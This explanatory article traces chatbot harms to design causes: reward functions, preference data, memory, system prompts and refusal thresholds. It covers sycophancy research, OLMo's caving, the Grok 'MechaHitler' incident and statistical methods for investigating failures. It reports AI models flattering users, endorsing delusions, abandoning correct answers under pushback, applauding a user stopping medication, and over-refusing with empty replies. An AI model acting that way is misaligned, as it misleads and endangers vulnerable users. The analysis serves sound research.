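# Why chatbots give harmful responses: reward functions, refusal tuning and known failure modes

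## How a chatbot's responses are shaped, and what counts as a design cause

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers to predict the text that comes next in a conversation. Developers train the model in several stages, which adjust these numbers, and then add standing instructions, stored notes about the user, and filters, but they do not write the replies themselves. A harmful response can originate in any of the training stages or additions, and readers can seldom tell which one from its wording.

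Many complaints about chatbots concern sycophancy, which is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. Suppose a man who has talked with a chatbot most evenings for two months writes that he feels well again and will stop taking his medication in the morning. The chatbot replies that it is proud of him for trusting himself and does not mention the doctor who prescribed the pills.

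The case is invented, but real replies have come close to it. In one that VentureBeat reproduced, ChatGPT wrote "I'm proud of you" in response to a message whose speaker said he had stopped his medications and left his family because of radio signals coming through the walls. VentureBeat presented the message as a commentator's example prompt, while Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* attributed it to a user.

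### Training the model

The developer first gathers a vast body of text, choosing what to include and what to throw out, and trains the model to predict it piece by piece. This produces the base model, which has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, which the company cleaned by removing duplicates and classifying the material. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a base model reproduces the patterns in its training text indiscriminately, including misinformation. Given the man's message, it might continue with a forum post cheering him on or with a pharmacist's warning.

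Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how bad training data spreads bad behaviour, contains a pair of responses that closely fits the man's case. A user who has taken the antidepressant sertraline for nine months feels fine and asks whether it is okay to just stop. One response congratulates the user and ends "you can simply stop taking the pills". The other also welcomes the recovery, but warns that stopping suddenly can cause discontinuation symptoms and bring the depression back, and recommends asking the doctor about tapering the dose. SFT will push a model towards whichever kind of response the developer chooses for the examples.

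The next stage works from comparisons. People see several responses to one prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual formulation, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

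If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters are equally likely to prefer either one. If answer A leads by two points, it predicts that they will prefer A about 88% of the time. The formula uses only raters' choices, not their reasons. If raters slightly prefer the warmer of two answers about stopping a medication, that answer gets the higher score, though nobody decided that it should. The scores therefore depend on whose judgments the developer uses. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data platforms. *From Tokens To Agents* notes that developers can also use Reddit upvotes or the judgments of other AI models.

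In reinforcement learning the model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model can supply the signal, but developers often combine several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's own rules, and whether users like the response. In simplified form, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

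$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r_i$ the separate reward signals and $w_i$ the weights that the developer gives them. The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the one that came out of SFT, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

Meta has published a set of such weights, which people chose and could have set differently. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on a third signal, called Love, was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Love is the predicted chance that a user would leave a heart on the reply.

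Reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts that a model already makes, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. So if a reward made applause common in a chatbot's responses, an earlier stage of training had already made it possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the process in production as rarely a single pass, because developers continually revise preference data, reward models and safety policies. The reward used to train a chatbot may therefore change from one month to the next.

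### The layers around the model

A developer can change much about a chatbot's responses without retraining the model by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* says that its periodic updates to Claude's prompt apply to its own website and apps but not to the API, through which other companies' software reaches the model. One model can therefore answer the same message differently in two products. Anthropic says it relies on both training and system prompt guidance for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Outsiders see only part of these instructions. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison concluded that crucial portions of Claude's prompt remain unpublished, after Claude described to him extra blocks for memory, search and other tools. A model's description of its own prompt is not strong evidence,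 but Anthropic's page also calls the published prompts the "core" prompts.

Memory also shapes responses, because many chatbots keep notes from past conversations and feed them into new ones. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people and tested models with and without that context. Overly affirmative replies tended to increase with the context. The largest increases came with a memory profile of the user, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more sycophantic when the added context was synthetic and unrelated to the user. In the invented case, then, what the chatbot has stored about the man and the mere presence of earlier conversation are separate possible causes.

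Safety filters are programs that check a conversation and block certain requests or replies. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards for blocking high-risk requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Training and filters together set the refusal threshold, the level of apparent risk above which a chatbot declines a request. If the threshold is too low, the chatbot declines harmless requests (over-refusal), and if it is too high, the chatbot gives help it should have withheld or given differently (harmful compliance).

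Refusing does not always protect the user, either. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental-health conversations for testing chatbots, includes one in which an anxious user cannot remember the name of a medication and wants to stop taking it right away. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal, so the user got no warning about stopping suddenly. The careful sertraline answer is a safe completion, a response that helps as far as is safe rather than helping fully or refusing.

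### Testing, release and the published target

Before release, the developer tests the candidate model and decides whether it is good enough. In 2025 OpenAI's procedure consisted of automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with other users'. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Usage patterns, such as daily return rate or session length, can serve as engagement metrics, which measure how much people use a product. The developer chooses what to measure and which results can stop a launch. When OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic.

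OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests for how well models follow it (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). The October 2026 version directs the model not to tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies closely to the man with the pills. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need it, but one that privately decides what they really want risks paternalism. The model should raise what the user may have overlooked and let the user decide.

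A response that applauds falls well short of that target, but the gap does not show what caused it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons for such gaps. Training may lag behind revisions to the Model Spec, or may accidentally teach the model something that contradicts it. No training covers every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation.

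### Design causes and emergent behaviour

A design cause is a developer's choice that made a harmful response more likely and that the developer could have made differently, whether or not anyone intended the effect. Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody requested in an instruction or intended a reward to produce. A response can be emergent and also have a design cause, though people often argue as if it must be one or the other. A developer can deliberately choose a reward or dataset that leads to behaviour nobody foresaw.

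Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, documented a clear example of a design cause in OLMo 3, a model with a public training pipeline. The pipeline uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on pairs of responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For nearly half the pairs, the chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. This is a sensible way to teach quality, but when a user pushed back against a correct answer to a factual question, the larger model switched to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

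OLMo's rate of caving rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO). The training data contained no overt example of caving, and only 4% of it was conversations with more than one turn. The model had learned a difference between its two teachers that no single preference pair showed. Training on those pairs alone gave a caving rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the preference labels were swapped.

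Nobody asked OLMo to give in, so the behaviour was emergent. The choice of teachers was still a design cause, because using different teachers changed the result.

Design causes can also be sorted by what the developer knew, according to whether their effects were intended, foreseen as side effects, or unforeseen. An effect is intended when the developer wanted the behaviour itself. Han and colleagues picked hearts as a signal partly because users tended to give them to encouraging replies, and the models they trained on hearts became more cheerful. Such warmth is harmless in most conversations, but a developer who intends it may not intend its effect on a man who is about to stop his medication.

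The same project had a side effect that the team foresaw. The team noticed that its Love reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data helped only marginally, so the team kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions that gave weight to Love.

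OLMo's caving looks like an unforeseen side effect. A failure mode is known if the developer had evidence of it before the harm occurred. Since August 2026, developers have had a published warning about pairing a strong, compliant teacher with a weak one, so the same side effect can count as a known failure mode if a developer uses that training recipe now.

### Four separate questions

Public arguments about harmful chatbot responses tend to conflate four questions: whether a design choice made the response more likely, whether the response harmed the user, whether the developer knew, and whether there was a workable alternative.

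Judging whether a design choice made a response more likely requires comparing how often the response occurs with and without that choice, which a single screenshot can't show. If a chatbot applauded the man's plan in three conversations out of a hundred before a change in training and in nine afterwards, the change is a design cause, even though most replies are still sound. The best evidence is an ablation, which repeats a training run or a test with one ingredient removed to see what that ingredient did. Swapping OLMo's labels was a similar experiment.

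How much harm a response does depends on the user as well as the text. The rubric in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) has separate scores for how severe the harm would be if the user followed the response and how likely the user is to act on it. A chatbot might use the same words to praise someone for giving up a vitamin or an antipsychotic, though giving up the antipsychotic can be more dangerous. A user who gives up an antipsychotic might still call their doctor despite the praise, or might have stopped taking it whatever the chatbot replied. If the message about radio signals was only an example prompt, ChatGPT's dreadful answer may have hurt no one.

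What a chatbot's makers knew matters when assigning blame, but it does not change whether their design caused a response. OLMo would have given in just as often whatever its makers had known. A company can also foresee a side effect without intending it, so saying that it did not intend an effect does not show that it was unaware of the risk.

An alternative design is workable only if it preserves most of what the original choice was for. Swapping OLMo's labels nearly eliminated the caving, but it trained the model to prefer the writing of a model about fifty times smaller, which no developer would want. Drawing the responses from a varied pool of models was more realistic, and by itself produced less than half the increase. Meta faced a similar tradeoff in choosing its weights. The version with a Love weight of 0.3 earned 28% more hearts than the baseline but lost 16% in helpfulness; at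 0.1 the figures were about 10% and 4%. Courts consider a similar question about alternatives when they decide whether a product's design was defective.

### Possible causes in the medication case

At least five explanations fit the exchange between the man and his chatbot.

- The developer rewarded approval. Ratings from users are gameable feedback if a model can raise them by harmful means, such as deceiving the user or encouraging a bad habit, and encouragement may simply have scored well.
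- The developer loosened a refusal rule. After complaints about over-refusal on medical topics it may have raised the threshold, and a message that once drew a caution no longer did.
- The chatbot has a known weakness in long conversations. Its replies may be sound in a fresh chat and deteriorate over weeks of shared history, and the developer may have had test results showing this.
- Training generalised in a way nobody planned. A model that learned to cheer people on in their exercise or their studies may have carried the habit over to medication.
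- The man asked for it. Weeks earlier he may have told the chatbot to back his decisions and stop lecturing him, and the memory feature kept the instruction.

These causes can also act together. A slight bias towards approval, learned from the reward, might go unnoticed in ordinary tests and appear only once the man's request for support is in the chatbot's memory.

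## Reproducing a harmful response and finding which part of the system produced it

An investigator can test the explanations for the medication case by running the conversation again and changing one part of the system at a time. If the memory feature kept the man's request for support, clearing the memory should make the chatbot applaud less often. If training taught the model to applaud, it should still do so in a new chat with no memory. These tests can rule out some explanations, but only if somebody saved enough to rebuild the original conditions.

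### What to save

A screenshot shows one reply and perhaps the message before it, but not the user's earlier requests or any text the product inserted unseen. The investigator needs the full transcript with dates, the exact model version, the system prompt, the contents of memory, the user's settings and the log of any filter that acted. Settings matter because ChatGPT lets users pick a base style such as Friendly and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). The user can save the transcript, memory and settings, but usually only the company has the complete system prompt and the filter logs.

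People often fail to record the model version. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built the test in *DelusionEval* from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and the model was unknown for 26% of the chatbot messages in their excerpts. Public evidence can also be deleted. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted about "white genocide". Someone deleted many of the replies within hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

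The developer may also withdraw the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could still use it in custom chatbots until 3 April. Old GPT-4o conversations now continue on newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so a user who reopens one and repeats a question is testing a different model.

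Some versions of GPT-4o stayed available longer through the API, but not chatgpt-4o-latest, which mattered most because it was meant to match what ChatGPT users got. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives its closing date as 17 February 2026. OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 snapshot, a frozen copy of the model, to close on 23 October 2026, and the last two text snapshots, from August and November 2024, to close on 14 January 2027. All three predate the sycophantic update of April 2025, so testing them cannot show what that update did.

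### Sampling the same conversation

A chatbot chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same conversation can end in a warning on one run and approval on the next. The investigator has to run the conversation many times, each time in a fresh session, and count how often the harmful response appears.

Moore and colleagues replayed real transcripts. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, scored its reply, then discarded that reply and continued to the user's next message in the original transcript. Every model therefore faced the same conversation, though its own replies may never have led to it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, instead had another model play the user for 20 turns. That method shows how a conversation develops, but the messages differ from run to run.

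Suppose the investigator runs the man's conversation 300 times and never sees the applause. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this probability to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs the limit is about 1%. That is a weak reassurance, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would turn up in 300 runs with a probability of only

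$$1 - 0.9999^{300} \approx 3\%$$

If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, whom Kirgis and colleagues cite. If 1% of them each had one conversation like the man's in a week, that failure rate would produce 800 harmful replies.

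Comparing two versions also requires large samples. If the chatbot applauds in 3 of 100 runs before a training change and 9 of 100 after it, the 95% interval for the increase is from slightly below zero to about 12 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference. If it applauds in 9 of 300 runs before and 27 of 300 after, the interval is roughly 2 to 10 points, and chance is a poor explanation.

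These calculations apply to one conversation. Even after running it 300 times, the investigator knows little about how the chatbot treats other people who want to stop their medication. To find that out, the investigator needs to run many different conversations.

Scoring can distort the count too. The model that Moore and colleagues used as a judge agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time. If a failure happens once in 10,000 replies, a judge that wrongly flags even 1% of sound replies will produce about 100 false flags for each real failure, so someone has to read the flagged replies. Definitions of failure also vary. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a test item as failed if any one of three replies fails. A chatbot that fails on a quarter of its tries, each independent of the others, gets a failure rate of 58% by that measure.

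### Changing one thing at a time

The investigator first confirms that the failure still occurs with every part of the system in place. They then remove or replace one part at a time, restoring the original before the next test.

**The system prompt.** If the failure becomes rarer without the system prompt, the prompt contributed to it, but training may have contributed too. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced a harmless habit, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, to a training reward that had favoured metaphors about creatures in its optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality had its own system prompt and accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. Someone who compared conversations with and without the Nerdy prompt could easily have blamed the prompt alone. But as mentions rose during training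 with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

**Memory.** Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models invented notes about users and asked questions whose answers should not have depended on the user's beliefs. Switching the notes off reduced sycophancy substantially but did not remove it, which suggests that memory amplified a tendency the models already had. Jain and Park's finding about unrelated context suggests also testing the chatbot with a stranger's notes. If it applauds as often with those as with the man's own, his stored request for support is probably not the reason.

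If a failure fades when the investigator cuts the early messages from the conversation history, the cause may be the length of the conversation or something particular in it. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when 350 earlier messages were added. To separate length from content, the investigator can delete only the message in which the man asked for support and keep the other weeks of conversation.

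If an older version of the model handles the same conversation well under the same prompt and memory, something in the later training probably caused the harmful response. In Moore and colleagues' replayed conversations, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, in 50.3% of replies, and the later GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. Such a comparison can show that a better response was achievable, but if the better model was released after the harm, the comparison does not show that the developer could have built that model in time.

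**Filters.** Outsiders can rarely switch a filter off, so they have to infer what it did from blocked or interrupted replies. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the model would sometimes start to print its instructions before something cut it off, which looked like a protective measure. He later added that the cause might have been a display bug in which the web page failed to show the tags in the prompt. Someone with access to the filter's logs could have checked which explanation was right.

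Testing each part alone can hide the fact that two parts cause a failure together. Suppose the chatbot applauds the man in 9% of runs normally, 2% with memory off, 2% with an older model, and 1% with both changes. Each change seems to account for almost the whole failure, because most of the harmful responses occur only when the new model's bias and the stored request are both present. Running all four combinations shows this, and both parts can then be design causes.

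### How a rerun can mislead

Researchers usually test chatbots through the API because they can automate it, but most people use an app or website, and either can give the worse replies. For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to conflicts that people had described on Reddit. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, but on one measure DeepSeek was much more sycophantic through the API. It told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases through the API, compared with 43% on its website.

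Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, escalation and other negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. The ChatGPT version also referred users to outside help 40 times as often. Results from the API alone therefore do not establish whether the product behaves harmfully.

Companies also change models without saying so. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to have a subtle effect, so it did not announce the update in advance. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. An investigator who runs the original version in March and the altered one in May could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of the alteration. Alternating the two versions on the same day avoids this. No one can now repeat the API tests by Kirgis and colleagues, because OpenAI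 has closed both of the endpoints they used.

Reruns can also mislead because people save replies that are shocking, so a fair rerun will usually look milder even if nothing has changed. When Moore and colleagues replayed their harmful conversations through GPT-4o, delusion-related behaviours appeared in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals, most of which also came from GPT-4o. They expected a drop because they had selected harmful conversations. They also lacked the original system prompts, the chatbot's memory of the users and possibly the exact model version, any of which could have made the original replies worse. A company therefore can't refute a complaint by rerunning the conversation a few times and getting acceptable answers.

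Users can also steer a chatbot by asking it to play a role or to stop disagreeing, and they may leave those requests out of what they share. The full transcript shows whether this happened. If it did, the investigator should measure how much steering it took, because a chatbot that drops its caution after one mild request has a different problem from one that does so after a hundred attempts.

### Grok in May and July 2025

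xAI twice blamed Grok's behaviour on its instructions and not on the trained model. In May 2025 Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online carried xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on 14 May, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The behaviour stopped within hours, which fits an edited prompt better than a retrained model.

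xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also promised stronger checks on prompt changes, because whoever made this one had got around the existing review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. Published prompts would let outsiders compare instructions with behaviour the next time.

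On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July added old instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI said that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the behaviour to three passages. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second instructed it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these passages led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

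In its full statement, reposted by the site *groks instructies*, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". It said it had deleted the instructions and then simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies. This is the right kind of test, but xAI gave no failure rates or sample sizes. If the test was sound, it shows that the instructions contributed. To show that the trained model did not contribute, xAI would have had to get similar replies from other models given the same instructions, and it reported no such test. Musk's explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", could equally describe a trained tendency or a bad instruction.

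Outsiders could check only part of this. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had added a line to the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the line on the night of 8 July, according to GitHub logs cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. That line was not among the three passages xAI blamed. Willison found that a passage xAI did blame, about offending people, never appeared in the published history. xAI said that separate code had added the old instructions, which could explain the absence, but outsiders could not confirm this. xAI updated the public record by hand, so it could differ from what was running.

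The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes an experiment with the published prompts. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API under different past prompts. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the prompts shifted the model's tendencies without replacing them. The test measured only political slant and could not include instructions that xAI had never published.

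A week after the MechaHitler posts, xAI explained two further faults in Grok 4, its newest model, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Willison and others had already reproduced the searches for Musk's views, which no official instruction called for. xAI fixed both faults by editing the prompt, although it traced them to web searches and the model's own reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI likewise used a system-prompt patch to curb GPT-4o's sycophancy, which had not started in the prompt, before it withdrew the retrained model.

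## Checking whether the reward favours the harmful response

If a chatbot still applauds the man's plan after an investigator has removed the system prompt, the memory and the filters, the cause is probably in its training. The reward is the easiest part of training to check. The developer can generate some replies that applaud the plan and others that tell the man to call his doctor first, then score them all. The reward gap is the average score of the applauding replies minus the average score of the cautious ones. If the gap is positive, reinforcement learning will usually make applauding replies more common.

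In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how such a gap arises and how far it can change a chatbot. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They count a response as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief the user has stated or implied, such as the man's belief that he can safely stop his pills overnight. They trace how a preference for agreement passes from the people who compare responses into the reward model, and then into the chatbot.

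### What raters prefer

The earlier evidence that raters sometimes prefer sycophantic answers comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two answers to each, one that persuasively endorsed the mistake and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. They could not look anything up, and they were judging someone else's misconception. The test was also hard because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

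The same team examined 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the rater's choice, though no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

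Newer work suggests that the bias towards agreement is smaller and varies more between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished justified agreement with a user's claim from unjustified agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers judgments from annotators in five countries. The difference was often largest when the user was right and agreeing was the better answer.

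When the user's claim needed correcting, the datasets differed in whether raters preferred agreement. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it, by 2.3 points. A developer's choice of ratings may therefore affect how sycophantic the reward is. Even well-founded agreement could cause trouble, because a reward model trained on many cases where the user was right might learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model on the data to test it.

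Raters might favour agreement for several reasons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may like the more supportive response or may share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but nobody has tested this directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not average out such a shift. They describe a plan for detecting the effect but have not yet measured it.

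### From raters' choices to reward scores

Read in reverse, the Bradley–Terry formula turns raters' choices into differences in score:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ over } B)}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds that a rater chooses A. If raters choose A 60% of the time, A leads by 0.4 points, and at 73% it leads by one point.

Now let $y_1$ be a response that agrees with the user's false belief and $y_0$ one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the reward gap $\Delta$ for a prompt $x$ equals the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement:

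$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_1)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_0)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \text{ over } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ over } y_0)}\right]$$

This average includes only comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, because comparing two flattering replies doesn't show whether raters prefer flattery to correction.

The win rate alone does not determine the sign of the gap. Suppose raters prefer most agreeing responses to a correction 60% of the time, but one in ten is so crude that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the few large losses outweigh the many narrow wins when the log-odds are averaged. The average is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about $-0.09$, so the reward slightly favours correction.

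Real choices may not fit any set of scores, for example if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is still certain to be positive if the raters' average log-odds exceed

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting these choices and every probability, real or predicted, lies between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 3 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.33, which corresponds to raters choosing agreement about 58% of the time. A weaker preference may or may not produce a gap.

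AI judges can also introduce a gap between the behaviour developers intend to reward and the behaviour they actually reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values such as empathy and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions, and on an opposite set for comparison.

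After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference had grown from 0.3 points after ten steps, and for supportiveness alone it reached 6 points. The team had deliberately picked values that were likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant grading instructions can reward sycophancy, but not how often they do.

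A developer's written principles also don't show whether the reward favours the harmful response. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rank responses according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They then worked out how much weight each model's rankings implicitly gave to various behaviours. Sycophancy had a positive weight in Gemma's rankings, a weight near zero in Qwen's and a negative one in GPT-OSS's. A developer who used Gemma as the judge would therefore have rewarded sycophancy despite the constitution. A gap in the data can also arise without a judge, as it did in the pairs that taught OLMo to cave, whose labels came from the choice of teacher models.

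### From reward scores to the chatbot

Reinforcement learning trades reward against distance from the reference model. With a single reward signal, and the weight of the penalty written as $1/s$ instead of $\beta$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $s$ is the optimisation strength. A large $s$ makes the penalty light, so that training pursues the reward harder. If training could find the exact best answer to this problem, it would be

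$$\pi_s(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the probability of each response that the reference model might give is multiplied by $e^{s\,r}$ and then rescaled. High-scoring responses gain at the expense of low-scoring ones.

To follow one behaviour, let $A$ be 1 when a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 when it does not. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the probability of agreement by

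$$P_{\text{after}}(A=1) - P_{\text{before}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\, e^{s\,r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when, among the reference model's own responses, those that agree carry larger weights on average than those that correct. For weak optimisation the change is approximately

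$$s \cdot p(1-p) \cdot \Delta$$

where $p$ is the probability of agreement before training. Since $s$ and $p(1-p)$ cannot be negative, the sign of the reward gap $\Delta$ decides the direction. This is the reward-gap condition: weak optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a certain false belief in 40% of its responses, every agreeing response scores one point more than every correcting one, and the optimisation strength is 1. The odds of agreement start at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Training multiplies them by $e^1$, about 2.72, which gives odds of 1.81 and a probability of 64%. If the reference model agrees only 2% of the time, the same reward raises agreement to just 5%.

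The difference comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. A model that assigns high probability to the factual answer rarely produces the agreeing response, so the reward changes that response's probability only slightly. Stronger optimisation weakens this protection. At a strength of 4, the model that started at 2% would agree 53% of the time. The protection may also fail where the question is less clear-cut. A model that never misstates what sertraline is might still sometimes congratulate and sometimes caution a man who says he feels well again.

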